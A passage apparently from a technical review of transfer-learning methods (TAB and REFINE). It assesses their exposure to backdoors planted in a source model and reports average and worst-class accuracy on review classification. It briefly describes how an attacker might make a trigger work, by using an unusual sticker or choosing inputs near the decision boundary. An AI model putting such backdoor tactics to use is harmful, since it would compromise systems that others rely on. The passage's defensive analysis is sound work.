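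TAB should be less exposed, because the source has no influence when the target model is confident. A trigger planted in the source would have no effect on a clear photograph unless it also made the target model unsure, as an unusual sticker might. An attacker could also choose photographs near the decision boundary, where the target model is already unsure. This protection comes from how the method works and is not guaranteed by its theorem. Fan and colleagues' simulations measure classification performance, not resistance to backdoors.

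The REFINE tests are a little better suited to finding defects, since they report accuracy on the worst class as well as on average. With book reviews as the source and kitchen product reviews as the target, REFINE had higher average accuracy than training from scratch (72.7% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on the worse of the two classes (65.5% against 68.6%). The worst-class figure varied by more than 6 points between REFINE's runs, so the drop may be due to chance, but it would not have been visible from the average alone.
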